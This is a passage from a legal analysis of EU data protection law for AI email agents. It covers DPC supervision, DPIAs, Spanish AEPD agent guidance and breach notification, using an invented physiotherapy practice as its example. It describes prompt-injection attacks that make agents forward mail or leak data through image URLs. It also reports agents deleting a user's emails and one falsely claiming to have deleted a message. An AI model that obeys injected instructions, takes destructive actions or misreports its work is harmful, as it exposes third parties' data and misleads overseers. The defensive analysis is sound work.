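The duty of secrecy solves most of Anna's problem with the sister, since writing to her would reveal that her brother is a patient and what he said about her. The plumber has no such duty and would have to argue that informing everyone who appears in his mail takes disproportionate effort. He often has only a first name, so he would have to collect more data about people to inform them. The EDPB accepts a similar argument for some web scraping, but a scraper may collect data on millions of people, while the plumber may have data on only a few hundred.

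Both must still inform the people who write to them directly, because Article 13 has only the first of these exceptions. An automatic reply comes too late, as the agent may already have read the email. Woollacott (2026), in *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements*, quotes the DPC telling companies that "no amount of post-processing transparency" makes up for failing to inform people beforehand. The DPC also objects to notices that are hard to find. Anna should therefore mention the agent next to her email address on the practice's website, in her email signature and on the intake form. Someone who got the address from a friend would still miss all three notices.

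The exception for disproportionate effort could spare a company that trains on mail from having to write to millions of people whose addresses it may not have. But relying on it would also confirm that these people do not know about the training, which counts against the company in the balancing test. By contrast, when Meta began training on public posts, but not private ones, it could notify people in Facebook and Instagram of their right to object, as the Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on Meta AI* describes.

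### The confidentiality of communications

A second EU law, the ePrivacy Directive of 2002, protects messages whether or not they contain personal data. Article 5(1) requires member states to prohibit "listening, tapping, storage or other kinds of interception or surveillance" of communications by anyone other than the users, unless the users concerned consent or a law authorises it. Since December 2020 the directive has covered webmail and messaging apps as well as telephone companies.

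Anna is a user of the service and the addressee of her mail, so she may read it and ask others to help her. Under Recital 27 of the directive, the transmission of an email is complete as soon as the addressee collects it, typically from the provider's server. An agent that collects the mail for Anna and then passes it to a model provider is therefore probably not intercepting it. After collection, her correspondents have to rely on the GDPR. The recital dates from a time when people downloaded their mail, and it is less clear when someone "collects" a message that stays on a webmail server for years.

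The directive is a greater obstacle for a company that both carries messages and reads them for its own purposes, such as a mail service that trains a model on its customers' mail. The company is not a party to the conversation, and the directive requires the consent of "the users concerned". The plural suggests that the sender has to agree as well as the recipient. In 2021, EU lawmakers passed a temporary exception to the prohibition so that messaging services could keep scanning for child abuse material. If that scanning needed a special law, training a commercial model probably needs one too.

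The DPC relied only on the GDPR in its December statement. It is the lead authority only under the GDPR, so regulators in other countries could still act against the same companies under their national versions of the directive.

### Supervision by negotiation

The commitments came out of what the Data Protection Commission (DPC) calls supervision, which it keeps separate from complaints and formal inquiries. Its September 2026 report, *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation*, describes supervision as a voluntary model based on engagement. Companies present a product before it handles any data, and the DPC tries to influence the design before the European launch.

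The Data Protection Commission (2026) counts about 180 AI products and services that it discussed with companies in this way between 2021 and 2025. The companies included Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, TikTok and X, and the technologies included agents. Most of the engagements ended in recommendations. According to Woollacott, 72% of the supervision unit's decisions, which the report calls recommendations, involved transparency. Deputy Commissioner Cathal Ryan said that AI accounts for 25% of the DPC's engagement with controllers and generative AI for 79% of that, or about a fifth of the total (Linkomies, *Ireland DPC prioritises AI and prepares to issue a report*). These figures measure the DPC's workload, not how many companies followed its advice.

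Two earlier cases show how the method works. In March 2025, LinkedIn told the Data Protection Commission (DPC) that it wanted to start training its own models on members' data in November. According to the *DPC statement on LinkedIn AI Training* (2025), the DPC reviewed the company's documents, identified risks and made recommendations. In June 2024, the DPC had got Meta to suspend its plans for training on public posts. Agence Europe's *DPC approves use of users’ public personal data for Meta AI training* (2025) reports that Meta resumed them in May 2025, after making changes that the DPC considered significant, and had to report back by October.

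If talks fail, the DPC can go to court. In August 2024 it applied urgently to the Irish High Court for action against X, which was using public posts to train its model Grok. The Law Society of Ireland's *DPC welcomes end of AI action against X* (2024) reports that X agreed to suspend the processing and later agreed to abide by that undertaking permanently, and the proceedings then ended.

The main advantage of this method is speed. The DPC got its result over private messages within weeks, apparently before training began. A formal inquiry into a large company can take years, by which time the model would already have been trained on the messages. A single round of talks also changed the plans of several companies.

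Outsiders can check very little of this informal process. Someone who writes to an agent's user cannot find out whether the agent's maker gave a commitment, or exactly what it promised. There is no reasoned decision for a court to review or another company to study. In a cross-border case, the lead authority normally has to send its draft decision to the other authorities concerned, which can object and take the dispute to the EDPB. Informal commitments bypass that procedure, although the DPC says it is cooperating with the other authorities.

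Breaking a promise is also not in itself an infringement of the GDPR, so the DPC would still have to prove that the training was unlawful. It has at least said publicly that training on private communications does not comply, and it would find that hard to retract. A suspended plan can return in a revised form, as Meta's plan to train on public posts did.

The British regulator, the ICO, works in a similar way but has been more open about whom it is dealing with. In its *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (24 November 2026), its chief executive, Paul Arnold, said that Meta had agreed to a voluntary monitoring and reporting scheme. He also said that the ICO had told Meta before the launch that both users and "the wider public" must be able to understand and control how Muse uses their data. "The wider public" could include people who write to Muse's users, but the ICO did not explain how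 they would exercise this control.

### Why the method does not reach a self-hosted agent

Negotiation works when one company controls the product for all its users and wants to sell it in the EU. The DPC can ask that company for documents before the launch, and a change the company makes to its systems protects everyone whose messages pass through them.

No such company runs OpenClaw. The OpenClaw Foundation publishes the program but receives no mail, so it has no mail-training plans to give up. It can also release new versions without anyone's cooperation, and people can download them from anywhere. Thousands of individual users make the decisions that matter to correspondents, such as which mailbox to connect and how long to keep transcripts. Many of these users are probably exempt from the GDPR, and the DPC could not negotiate with the rest one by one.

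The model provider is the only point in the chain where the Irish commitments might still help. If Anna's provider is among the companies that gave them, it has promised not to train on private communications. But the DPC described plans to use data that a company's own agent or similar tool would extract from message services. A self-hosted agent, by contrast, sends the provider a block of text that may contain emails, web pages and Anna's instructions, and it may not label which is which. The provider may not know it has received a private message, and the DPC has not said whether the commitments apply in that case. For now, Anna has to rely on the provider's terms and choose a contract that rules out all training.

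She could also choose a provider that the DPC does not supervise. *Agents of Chaos* used models from different countries, and an OpenClaw user can switch between them by changing a setting. A provider with no establishment in the EU has no lead authority, so each national regulator has to deal with it separately.

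## Impact assessments and the Spanish guidance on agents

A large company can discuss a planned agent with the DPC before launch. No regulator reviews a self-hosted agent before its user switches it on, so that review falls to the controller. If the processing is likely to be high-risk, Article 35 of the GDPR requires the controller to write a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) beforehand. A private user covered by the household exemption doesn't have to write one, but Anna the physiotherapist may have to.

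### When Article 35 requires a DPIA

The general test in Article 35(1) requires an impact assessment when a type of processing is likely to result in a high risk to people's rights and freedoms, given its nature, scope, context and purposes. The article mentions new technologies as a reason for particular attention, but a new technology does not necessarily create a high risk.

Article 35(3) names three cases that always require a DPIA:

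- systematic and extensive automated evaluation of people, including profiling, that leads to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects;
- large-scale processing of special category data or data on criminal convictions;
- large-scale systematic monitoring of a publicly accessible area.

Few mail agents clearly fit any of these. For other processing, controllers use WP248, guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2017 and the EDPB endorsed in 2018. The guidelines contain nine criteria, which also appear in the EDPB's *Template [2026] for Data Protection Impact Assessment (‘DPIA’)* (2026), a draft form for writing DPIAs:

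1. evaluation or scoring of people, including profiling;
2. automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects;
3. systematic monitoring;
4. sensitive or highly personal data;
5. large-scale processing;
6. matching or combining datasets;
7. data about vulnerable people, who have little power against the controller;
8. innovative use of technology;
9. processing that prevents people from exercising a right or using a service.

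Under WP248, processing that meets two criteria usually needs a DPIA, and processing that meets only one sometimes does. If processing meets two criteria but the controller considers the risk acceptable without a DPIA, the controller should record the reasons.

National authorities also publish lists of processing that requires a DPIA. The Dutch list has 17 entries, including large-scale processing of health data and large-scale processing or systematic monitoring of communications data. The EU's digital package would replace the national lists with common ones.

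### What a DPIA contains

Under Article 35(7), a DPIA must contain at least a systematic description of the processing and its purposes, an assessment of whether the processing is necessary and proportionate, an assessment of the risks to data subjects, and the measures the controller plans to take against those risks. Where appropriate, the controller must also seek the views of data subjects or their representatives. If the risk changes, the controller must review the DPIA where necessary.

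The EDPB's template is optional. According to the EDPB's *Enhancing compliance and consistency* (2026), the public consultation on it ran until 9 June, after which all the authorities were to start adopting it, either as their only form or as a model for national forms.

The template separates the effects of processing that works as designed from the effects of accidents, attacks and malfunctions. The AEPD's guidance on agents makes a similar distinction, calling an effect that is certain to occur a "critical impact" and one that may or may not occur a "risk". Even when a mail agent works perfectly, the model provider receives what patients wrote. The controller cannot dismiss that effect as unlikely and has to show that it is proportionate. Forwarding a conversation to a stranger is a risk, which the controller can make less likely or less harmful.

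Controllers rate their own risks, which is a weakness, but a low rating does not bind the data protection authority. *DPIA* (Rijo, 2026) reports that FC Barcelona rated 14 of 17 risks as low and was still fined under Article 35.

#### When the controller must consult the regulator

Article 36 requires the controller to consult the supervisory authority before processing begins if the DPIA indicates a high risk "in the absence of measures taken by the controller to mitigate the risk". Regulators apply this only when a high risk remains after the planned measures, although the literal wording would require consultation on nearly every DPIA. According to A&O Shearman's *EDPB publishes draft DPIA template for public consultation*, the template likewise has the controller reassess the remaining risk before approving the processing, rejecting it or referring it to the authority.

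The authority has eight weeks to give written advice if it considers that the processing would break the law. It can extend this period by six weeks in complex cases, and it can also prohibit the processing.

WP248's examples of a remaining risk that is too high include harm that people may be unable to overcome and a risk that seems obvious, such as an unpatched, well-known vulnerability. Prompt injection is a well-known vulnerability that no patch can fully remove, so the controller has to limit what a successful attack could do.

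### Does every agent need a DPIA?

The AEPD considers agents a new technology but does not think that they always require a DPIA. Whether one is needed depends on the processing and on the type of agent. An organisation could use one agent for several activities and need a DPIA for only some of them. If it already has a DPIA for an activity, it should review that DPIA when it adds an agent. Even if there is no DPIA, the AEPD expects the organisation to carry out risk management again, because the agent changes the nature of the processing.

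Law firms put more weight on reassessment. Osborne Clarke's *AEPD guidance on agentic AI and data protection* (2026) says that adding an agent will often be a genuine change in the processing. Freshfields' *Autonomous AI Agents and the GDPR* says that adding one "may require" a new risk assessment or DPIA. Neither firm says that agents almost always trigger a reassessment.

The case for that stricter view rests on counting the WP248 criteria. An agent probably meets one criterion as innovative technology, and most business mailboxes contain something that meets a second, such as a customer's illness or an employee's complaint. By this count, almost every agent that reads a firm's mail would need a DPIA.

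But counting is only a rule of thumb, and the legal test is whether a high risk is likely. An agent that checks train times for a company's staff may be innovative without threatening anyone's rights. Agents will also stop being innovative at some point, but giving one access to a whole mailbox will still be dangerous. The stricter view is close to right for agents with that much access, because of their access rather than their novelty.

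### What the Spanish guidance recommends

The AEPD published its 71-page guidance on 18 February 2026. Pliauškaitė, in *Notes from the IAPP Europe*, describes the AEPD as the first European data protection authority to issue such elaborate guidance on agents. The AP, not the AEPD, supervises Anna, but the guidance interprets the same regulation.

The AEPD's method of first imagining a person in the agent's place is useful for more than identifying the controller. In its example, an agent notices a business trip in an employee's calendar, compares hotels, checks the weather and buys tickets. An office assistant or a travel agency would use the same data, and the basic legal analysis would be the same. The controller deals with these ordinary questions first, then examines what the agent adds, such as a lasting memory and connections to more companies.

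#### Memory and its compartments

An agent's working memory includes short-term memory for the current run and long-term memory that lasts between conversations. Long-term memory can hold facts about people, records of past tasks and rules for carrying out new ones. The AEPD treats activity logs as another kind of memory because they can contain the same personal data.

An organisation can keep an agent's memory in one store and let the agent decide what to use, or divide it by activity, case and user. The AEPD leaves the degree of separation to the controller but warns about undivided memory. In its example, a customer service agent stores the details of every complaint, and a customer uses cleverly worded questions to extract information about other customers or staff. In Anna's practice, undivided memory could lead the agent to mention one patient's back operation in a reply to another.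 She could safely share her opening hours and cancellation rules across all cases and keep each patient's messages separate.

Controllers should also ask whether they need old cases. An agent may give better answers if it remembers earlier customers, but then it uses their data to serve someone else, and the AEPD says the controller has to consider whether that is lawful.

The AEPD recommends fixed retention periods for each category of data and each component of the system. Unused entries should expire automatically, and the controller should look for stored passwords and delete those the agent does not need. It should also be possible to switch off long-term memory, either entirely or for risky tasks. Telling the agent to ignore its memory is not the same, because the data remain stored.

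Logs are harder to deal with because they also protect people. Without them, Anna could not find out which messages the agent opened before a leak. But if an organisation uses one language model for several activities, the model's logs can combine data about the same person from all of them. The AEPD proposes that the model component record only the origin and type of each request, while the controller keeps the content in separate logs for each activity, under its own retention rules. Anna can follow this approach only if her provider offers a contract under which it does not retain prompts.

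#### Access and erasure requests

People should not lose any of their rights because a controller uses an agent. The AEPD therefore wants memory and logs to be designed to let people access, correct and erase their data, and restrict or object to its processing.

If a patient asks Anna for everything she holds about his knee, she needs to search more than her mailbox. The agent may have saved a note, several transcripts and a draft, and its memory search index may contain a numerical version of the note. Her model provider and any other processors may also hold copies. Searching for the patient's name would miss a note that calls him only "the runner who comes on Tuesdays". The AEPD recommends a catalogued memory that the controller can search by content. OpenClaw's plain text files only partly provide this.

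An access request can also cover what users type. If Anna asks the agent whether a certain patient is the one who always complains, her question is personal data about him. The AEPD notes that people may have a right of access to such prompts.

Erasure requires the same search, followed by deletion in each place. The agent's assurance is not enough, since Ash reported deleting an email that still existed on the provider's website. The AEPD's *Asistentes y agentes de IA*, ten recommendations for individual users, gives the same warning about commercial assistants and advises users to delete data through the service's own controls, because deleting a chat, deleting a memory and disconnecting an app have different effects. The provider may also keep data for security or because a court ordered it to.

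A request can also cover the patient's file. Dutch law normally requires Anna to keep it for 20 years, but she must destroy it earlier if the patient asks, unless someone else has a substantial interest in keeping it or another law forbids destroying it. Even if she has to keep the file, she has no reason to keep copies in the agent's transcripts. She may be able to justify keeping a short security log if it records which message the agent opened but not the text.

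#### Less data at each step

Data minimisation depends on how the controller designs the task. To check whether an employee is on an event's guest list, an agent could download the whole list or ask the organiser about that one person. The AEPD also applies the principle to individual steps. A program that checks an email's grammar does not need the recipient's name, and the program that sends the email needs the address but does not need to analyse the text.

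The AEPD also suggests filters between steps, possibly using small language models, to remove personal data before the agent contacts an outside service. These would only partly help Anna. A filter can delete a patient's name but leave a description of an accident that the local newspaper reported, which could still identify the patient. A filter built on a language model also makes mistakes.

An agent can also expose less personal data than a person would. It could check a sensitive record and return only the result, so no employee sees the rest. The AEPD wants controllers to look for such improvements when they redesign a process.

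#### Actions that nobody can undo

The AEPD describes four degrees of autonomy, from an agent that only makes proposals to one that acts while a person watches. The controller should choose the degree for each activity and justify the choice in writing.

People should approve actions with serious or irreversible effects before the agent carries them out. The AEPD's examples include permanent deletion, payments and sending messages. If the agent may change personal data, the controller should consider whether it can restore the earlier version. A backup can restore a deleted appointment, but it can't undo the disclosure of personal data in an email sent to a stranger. Hennis (2026) similarly argues in *AI Agents Need Keys, Not Blank Cheques* that a check after the action is complete is an audit rather than oversight.

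Approval works only if the person approving has enough information, enough time and the authority to refuse. The AEPD warns about automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output without much thought. It also objects to blaming the supervisor for a badly designed system. If Anna approves 60 drafts in ten minutes after her last patient, the approval procedure is formally in place but provides little protection.

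### The rule of 2

The most practical part of the guidance is a limit on what an agent may combine. It began as a browser security rule at the Chromium project in 2021, and Meta and others later adapted it to agents. In the AEPD's version, an agent should never do all three of the following without human supervision:

- process content from sources that the controller does not control;
- access sensitive information;
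- take actions automatically.

The AEPD explains the rule with the example of an agent that answers email. The agent receives messages that may contain attacks, has unrestricted access to sensitive information on the user's systems, and can write a reply, change its long-term memory or copy data elsewhere. A controller should not allow this configuration.

The rule permits three combinations, each with a condition:

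| What the agent combines | Condition |
|---|---|
| Uncontrolled content and sensitive information | No automatic action without human supervision, whether its effect is inside or outside the organisation |
| Sensitive information and automatic actions | The controller guarantees the integrity and security of all the information the agent uses |
| Uncontrolled content and automatic actions | No access to sensitive information or personal data |

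For an ordinary mailbox, the only realistic combination is uncontrolled content and sensitive information. Anyone can write to a mailbox, so its owner can't guarantee the integrity of what arrives. Reading mail also gives an agent access to personal data, since even the sender's address usually counts. A mail agent can therefore follow the rule only if a person supervises its actions.

The AEPD defines an action broadly. By default, OpenClaw saves notes on its own initiative, which changes its long-term memory, so it breaks the rule even if its user approves every outgoing email. Opening a web address should also count as an action. The AEPD describes an attack in which the agent tries to load an image from the attacker's server and includes stolen data in the address, which sends the data out without any email.

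The rule would also have prohibited the set-up in *Agents of Chaos*, although people there got the agents to disclose mail without using hidden text.

The AEPD calls the rule a minimum that focuses on cybersecurity. An agent can satisfy it and still collect too much data, use outdated information or send every message to a provider that uses the messages for training. The rule is not law, so breaking it is not in itself an infringement, but a controller that ignored it would have trouble showing that its security measures were appropriate.

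#### The version for private users

The February guidance left out domestic use. On 27 October 2026 (Europa Press, *AEPD insta a no dar autorizaciones permanentes a agentes de IA*, 2026), the AEPD addressed ten recommendations to individuals. It advises them against telling an agent to summarise new emails and answer them all, because that combines strangers' content, private information and the power to act. If users need this combination, the AEPD advises them to require confirmation before any outward action. This advice is looser than the rule for organisations because it does not mention changes to the agent's memory.

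The AEPD adds that limits written into the agent's instructions help guide it but do not replace permissions and confirmations. It also reminds users that their own authorisation does not let them do whatever they like with other people's data. For someone in Anna's position in version A, this is advice and probably not a legal duty. Hennis reports that people at work are told more firmly to use only the assistants their organisation has authorised and never to connect work email to a personal AI account.

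### Guidance from other EU regulators

The EDPB does not appear to have adopted guidelines on agents by early December 2026. Its list of AI documents contained none in the spring, its July guidelines deal with scraping for model training, and the main items from its November plenary were data transfers to South Korea and rules for processors within corporate groups.

Other national authorities have published shorter statements. The AP warned about security in February, and the DPC issued a statement about training in December. Outside the EU, the ICO published a commentary on agents in January. Freshfields treats the Spanish guidance as the current benchmark and a likely preview of what other regulators will expect. That prediction is reasonable, but the AP has not adopted the guidance, and Anna could not rely on it as a defence if the AP took a stricter view.

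### A DPIA for Anna's practice

Suppose Anna is considering whether to do a DPIA before she installs the agent for her physiotherapy practice. Her planned use clearly meets three of the nine criteria. The mailbox contains health data, her patients count as vulnerable because they depend on her for treatment, and the agent is an innovative use of technology. It may also meet the criterion on combining datasets if the agent merges mail, calendar and notes in ways her patients would not expect. If the agent builds notes on each patient's health and habits, that begins to resemble profiling.

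She does not meet the criterion on scale. Under recital 91, processing of patients' data by an individual physician or other health care professional should not count as large-scale, and a DPIA should not be mandatory in such cases. For the same reason, the case in Article 35(3) on large-scale processing of special category data does not apply to her. A clinic with many therapists could not use the same argument.

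Recital 91 could exempt Anna from the DPIA requirement. WP248 supports this to some extent, because it gives an individual health professional as an example of someone who does not need a DPIA despite meeting the criteria on sensitive data and vulnerable people. Meeting two criteria therefore does not necessarily mean that someone in her profession needs a DPIA.

However, the example describes a professional who keeps patient records in the usual way, while Anna wants to let software that follows instructions in text from strangers read her patients' messages and send them to a model provider. The recital explains what "large-scale" means. It cannot override the general test in Article 35(1), which also covers small-scale processing if it is likely to result in a high risk. The better view is that her default installation needs a DPIA. She could argue that a much more limited agent does not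 need one, but she would have to write down her reasons, which would be most of the work of a short DPIA.

#### Purpose and necessity

Anna wants to answer appointment requests on the same day. An online booking calendar could do this without a language model, and if that solved the problem, the agent would not be necessary. Suppose she already has such a calendar, but many patients still prefer to write to her.

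She then drops the plan to connect the whole mailbox and gives the agent read-only access to a new address for appointments, where she asks patients to leave out medical details. The agent shows her drafts, which she copies into her mail program herself. It cannot send anything, open web pages or save notes. This follows the rule of 2, because the agent reads strangers' messages and some sensitive information but takes no action that has an effect by itself.

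The model provider is certain to receive patients' names and appointment times, and sometimes the reason for a visit. Anna considers this proportionate if the provider acts as her processor and does not train on the data, and if patients know about the agent and can telephone instead. Before deciding, she asks a few patients what they think.

#### Four risks

The ratings in this table are estimates for the invented practice.

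| Risk | With the default installation | Measures | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions make the agent forward patients' messages | High: serious harm and a realistic chance | Read-only access, no web access, appointments address only | Low: the agent has no means of sending, but software flaws are possible |
| A reply gives one patient another patient's details | Medium | A separate session for each conversation; Anna reads each draft and checks the recipient | Low to medium: she may overlook a mistake |
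| Transcripts accumulate and a thief or malware copies them | High | Memory off, encrypted disk, deletion after seven days, a separate computer | Low: a few days of appointment messages |
| The provider or another company keeps or misuses the messages | Medium to high | Business contract, no training, shortest available retention, no other outside services | Medium: Anna depends on the provider's security and honesty |

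She also needs a way to stop the agent, so she writes down how to revoke its access to the mailbox and tries this once before the first patient's message arrives. Before any patient writes, she also tests the agent with invented messages, including a few with hidden instructions. She repeats this test after each update.

#### Is the remaining risk high?

The remaining risk is moderate. A successful attack could still distort a draft, and a breach at the provider could reveal who is seeing a physiotherapist and when. But nobody could obtain ten years of treatment details through this agent. Anna can reasonably start without consulting the AP.

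A stricter assessor might point out that some patients will describe their illnesses even if Anna repeatedly asks them not to. One leaked message could seriously harm a patient who is hiding a condition from an employer. The GDPR sets no numerical scale for judging these risks. If Anna finds after a month that half the messages contain medical details, the DPIA is no longer accurate and she has to review it.

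The default installation gives a different result. After the published attacks of early 2026, Anna could not call a leak unlikely. If she still wanted to use this setup, she would have to consult the AP under Article 36, and judging by its public advice, the AP would almost certainly object.

### Can anyone assess an open-ended agent in advance?

A DPIA has to describe the planned processing systematically. Anna can do that for an agent that drafts replies about appointments. If she told an agent to "take care of my practice", she could not know which files it would open, what it would conclude from them or which companies it would contact. According to this objection, a DPIA for such an agent cannot describe the actual processing, because the agent chooses its steps after the controller has signed the document.

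The AEPD says in its guidance that small differences, such as a delay in a service's response, can lead an agent to take a different path. Advance audits and tests are less reliable when the same input can produce very different sequences of actions. Errors also accumulate over long tasks. If each step had a 99% chance of being correct and the steps were independent, an agent would complete a 20-step task without error only about 82% of the time. Freshfields gives the example of a request to reschedule all client meetings affected by a new travel policy, which could set off searches and messages across several systems without a human deciding on any step.

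A controller can assess the limits of an agent without predicting its steps. For example, Anna can list the mailboxes the agent can reach, the services it can contact, the actions it can take and how long it can keep data. She can then assess the worst that could happen within those limits.

The AEPD recommends several controls of this kind:

- a list of approved services, with a maximum set of tools and data for each activity;
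- a maximum number of steps, and an automatic stop if the agent begins to collect or send data in bulk;
- fixed main stages, with the agent free to work out only the details within each stage.

It disagrees that unpredictability is inherent in agents and attributes it to systems without adequate controls.

This reply is convincing for leaks. An agent without access to treatment files can't disclose them, whatever it does. But the limits have to be technical, because an instruction not to open the files relies on the language model to follow it, and nobody can predict the model's behaviour.

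Access limits are less useful for controlling what an agent infers. The agent could conclude from three cancelled appointments and a question about exercises that a patient is pregnant, and mention this in a draft to her husband, who shares her email address. All the data it used was within the permitted limits, so a list of data sources would not have revealed the problem. Anna can reduce this risk by reading the drafts and forbidding the agent to guess about health, but she cannot rule it out in advance.

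The reply also works only if the limits on the agent are narrow. If the agent can use every account, contact any website and install new tools, the worst case includes almost everything that could happen to the data. A controller who carried out the DPIA honestly would then find a high risk, and would have to narrow the agent's access or consult the authority. The controller would not need to predict what the agent will do, because the agent's broad permissions are already reason enough not to proceed.

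Even a sound DPIA can become outdated without any decision by the controller. The model provider may replace the model, or an update may turn on a function that was off. The AEPD wants controllers to decide when updates take effect and to be able to return to an earlier version. Anna can do this for the program on her own computer. But if her provider withdraws the model she tested, she must either test the new one before she lets it read her patients' mail or stop using the agent.

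## When an agent leaks a mailbox: breach notification step by step

Anna's impact assessment covered possible leaks. After a leak, Articles 33 and 34 of the GDPR determine whom a controller must tell and how quickly, and Article 82 gives the people affected a claim for compensation.

### Which failures count as a breach

Article 4(12) defines a personal data breach as a "breach of security" that leads to the accidental or unlawful destruction, loss or alteration of personal data, or to unauthorised disclosure or access. The EDPB's *Guidelines 9/2022 on personal data breach notification under GDPR* (2023) distinguish breaches of confidentiality, integrity (someone or something alters the data) and availability (the data are lost or inaccessible). Many of the examples in the guidelines resemble what AI agents do, although the guidelines do not mention agents.

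An agent that emails one patient's exercise plan to another patient causes a confidentiality breach, even though nobody attacked it. The EDPB's examples include a bank customer receiving someone else's statement and student data going to the wrong mailing list. A leak after prompt injection is also a confidentiality breach, but the recipient is probably hostile.

An agent that deletes emails from an inbox, as OpenClaw did with many of a Meta employee's, causes an availability breach. This is still a breach if the owner can restore the messages from a backup, though it may then be too minor to report. The consequences matter more than the length of the interruption. The EDPB contrasts a hospital that temporarily cannot open critical medical data with a media company that cannot send its newsletter for a few hours.

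An exposed control panel is harder to classify, because a stranger could have got in but perhaps nobody did. The EDPB gives a comparable example, in which a web hosting company finds a flaw that lets any user open other users' accounts. If there is no evidence that anyone exploited the flaw, the EDPB says a notifiable breach may not have occurred, although the flaw may still infringe Article 32. This helps a controller whose access logs show no strangers, but a controller without logs lacks evidence only because nothing would have recorded an intrusion. The EDPB advises controllers to notify when in doubt, and that advice fits a panel that gave access to patients' mail for several weeks.

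#### Can an agent breach security by using its own permissions?

Anna's agent forwarded the conversation using permissions she had given it. It did not guess a password or get around a barrier, so one could argue that there was no breach of security. Article 4(12) covers only disclosures that result from a breach of security, and that condition would be superfluous if any unwanted disclosure were enough. On this reading, Anna may have infringed Article 32 by setting up the agent badly, but she has no breach to report.

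The EDPB's examples suggest that a breach can occur even when an organisation is using its own systems in the ordinary way, as when a bank posts a statement to the wrong customer. The EDPB adds that a security incident can also arise without an outside attacker, from internal processing that breaches security principles.

Technical permission is also different from authorisation. Google's permission lets the agent send any email to anyone, but Anna only wanted it to answer her mail, so forwarding 40 patients' health details to a stranger is a breach. If technical permission were decisive, the controllers who gave their agents the most access would have the fewest breaches to report. Sending patients' messages to the model provider is not a breach of security, because Anna chose to do that, though it may break other rules.

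The agent's email to a patient's employer about an unpaid invoice falls between these cases. It reached the address the agent had chosen and served a purpose Anna had given the agent. If she had written it herself, it would have been an unlawful disclosure but hardly a security incident. But she never decided to send it and would have forbidden it, so it is closer to a misdirected letter, and she should treat it as a breach, though a court could disagree. The EDPB says there is no penalty for reporting an incident that turns out not to be a breach, although a report may lead the AP to look at her security.

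### What Articles 33 and 34 require

The controller must document every breach, including its effects and what the controller did about it. The EDPB suggests keeping an internal register. A controller that decides not to report a breach should also write down why, because the supervisory authority can ask to see these records.

Who else must be told depends on the risk to the people whose data was leaked. Article 33 requires the controller to notify the supervisory authority unless the breach is "unlikely to result in a risk" to those people's rights and freedoms. Article 34 requires it to tell the data subjects too if a high risk is likely. The higher threshold is meant to spare people frequent messages about minor incidents.

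The controller must notify the authority without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach. The 72 hours include weekends, and a later notification must include reasons for the delay. Article 34 sets no limit in hours for telling data subjects, but the EDPB interprets "without undue delay" to mean as soon as possible.

A notification describes the breach, its likely consequences and the measures taken or planned, gives the approximate number of people and records affected, and names a contact. The controller can give estimates and send the remaining details later. Wyrick's *5 key takeaways from the EDPB's final guidelines* quotes separate EDPB guidance under which a controller need not postpone notification until it has fully assessed the risk.

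A processor has to tell the controller about a breach without undue delay and without first assessing the risk. The GDPR sets no deadline in hours, so the contract should specify one. In principle, the controller becomes aware of the breach when the processor informs it.

If someone breaks into the model provider's systems, the provider must therefore tell Anna. Its duty is less obvious when the mail leaves from her own machine. If the provider's misuse checks flag the hidden instruction on Saturday and an employee sees that patients' data have gone to a stranger, Article 33(2) arguably requires the provider to warn Anna, because it was processing those messages on her behalf.

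### When is a controller "aware"?

The 72 hours start when the controller becomes aware of the breach, which may be long after the leak. According to the EDPB, a controller is aware once it has a reasonable degree of certainty that a security incident has compromised personal data. After the first sign of a possible breach, it may investigate briefly without yet counting as aware. But it must start investigating promptly, and a controller that ignores a warning about a real breach may violate Article 33.

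An entry in the agent's log does not make Anna aware of the breach. The entry was on her computer from Friday night, but no person had read it, and the agent is neither her employee nor her processor. If the program had sent an alert to her phone on Saturday morning, she would have had to look into it that day.

### Anna's weekend

In version B, the agent forwards a conversation containing health details of 40 patients. The law sets only some of the times in this table, and the others show what a careful controller could do.

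| Time | Event | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Friday, 22:00 | The agent forwards the conversation to an outside address. | The breach occurs, but no deadline is running. |
| Monday, 09:00 | Anna reads the log and sees the forwarded message. | She is aware, and the 72 hours begin. |
| Monday, 09:15 | She revokes the agent's access to the mailbox and copies the logs. | She has stopped further leaks and kept the evidence. |
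| Monday, midday | She has a list of the patients in the conversation. | She can assess the risk. |
| Monday afternoon and Tuesday | She telephones the patients and sends the AP a first notification. | She meets Articles 34 and 33. |
| Thursday, 09:00 | The 72 hours end. | A later notification needs reasons. |
| The following weeks | She sends the AP anything new and completes her register. | The notification and her records are complete. |

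Strictly, she has until 10:00 on Thursday, because the EU's general rules on time limits leave out the hour in which the event happened. If the time limit had started with the leak, the deadline would have been 22:00 on Monday.

#### What she has to find out

The agent ran for 59 hours between the leak and its discovery, so Anna has to check everything it did during that time. She compares its transcripts with the sent folder and any activity records her mail service keeps. She also reads the memory files, in case the agent saved the hidden instruction as a note and would follow it again. She cannot rely on the agent's account, which may be wrong, as Ash's was in *Agents of Chaos*.

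She may find that the agent forwarded several conversations. Each is a separate breach, but the EDPB accepts one notification for several breaches if the same type of data was breached in the same way within a fairly short time. Agents are likely to cause breaches like this because they can repeat the same mistake many times before anyone notices.

#### Whom she has to tell

Anna has to notify the AP because she cannot say that the breach is unlikely to put the patients at risk. The EDPB says that harm such as discrimination or damage to reputation should be considered likely when a breach involves health data. The recipient is unknown and probably malicious, the messages identify the patients by name, and nobody can undo the disclosure. These facts make the risk high, so she also has to tell the patients.

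The risk depends heavily on who receives the data. If the agent had mistakenly sent the conversation to a physiotherapist Anna regularly works with, and that colleague had deleted it unread, Anna might reasonably have concluded that no risk remained. She would then only have had to record the breach.

Article 34(3) excuses a controller from telling the people affected if the data were unintelligible to outsiders, for example because of encryption, if the controller has since removed the high risk, or if contacting everyone would take disproportionate effort. In the last case, the controller must make a public announcement or do something equally effective. None of these exceptions applies to Anna, because the stranger received readable text, asking the stranger to delete it would not remove the risk, and 40 telephone calls are not a disproportionate effort.

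She should contact the patients directly and specifically about the breach, not as part of a newsletter. The EDPB warns against using a compromised channel, since an attacker could use it to impersonate the controller, so phone calls or letters are better than emails from the leaked mailbox. She tells the patients what the stranger received and advises them to distrust messages that mention their treatment, even if these appear to come from her. If she decides not to tell them, the AP can order her to.

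### What if there is no log?

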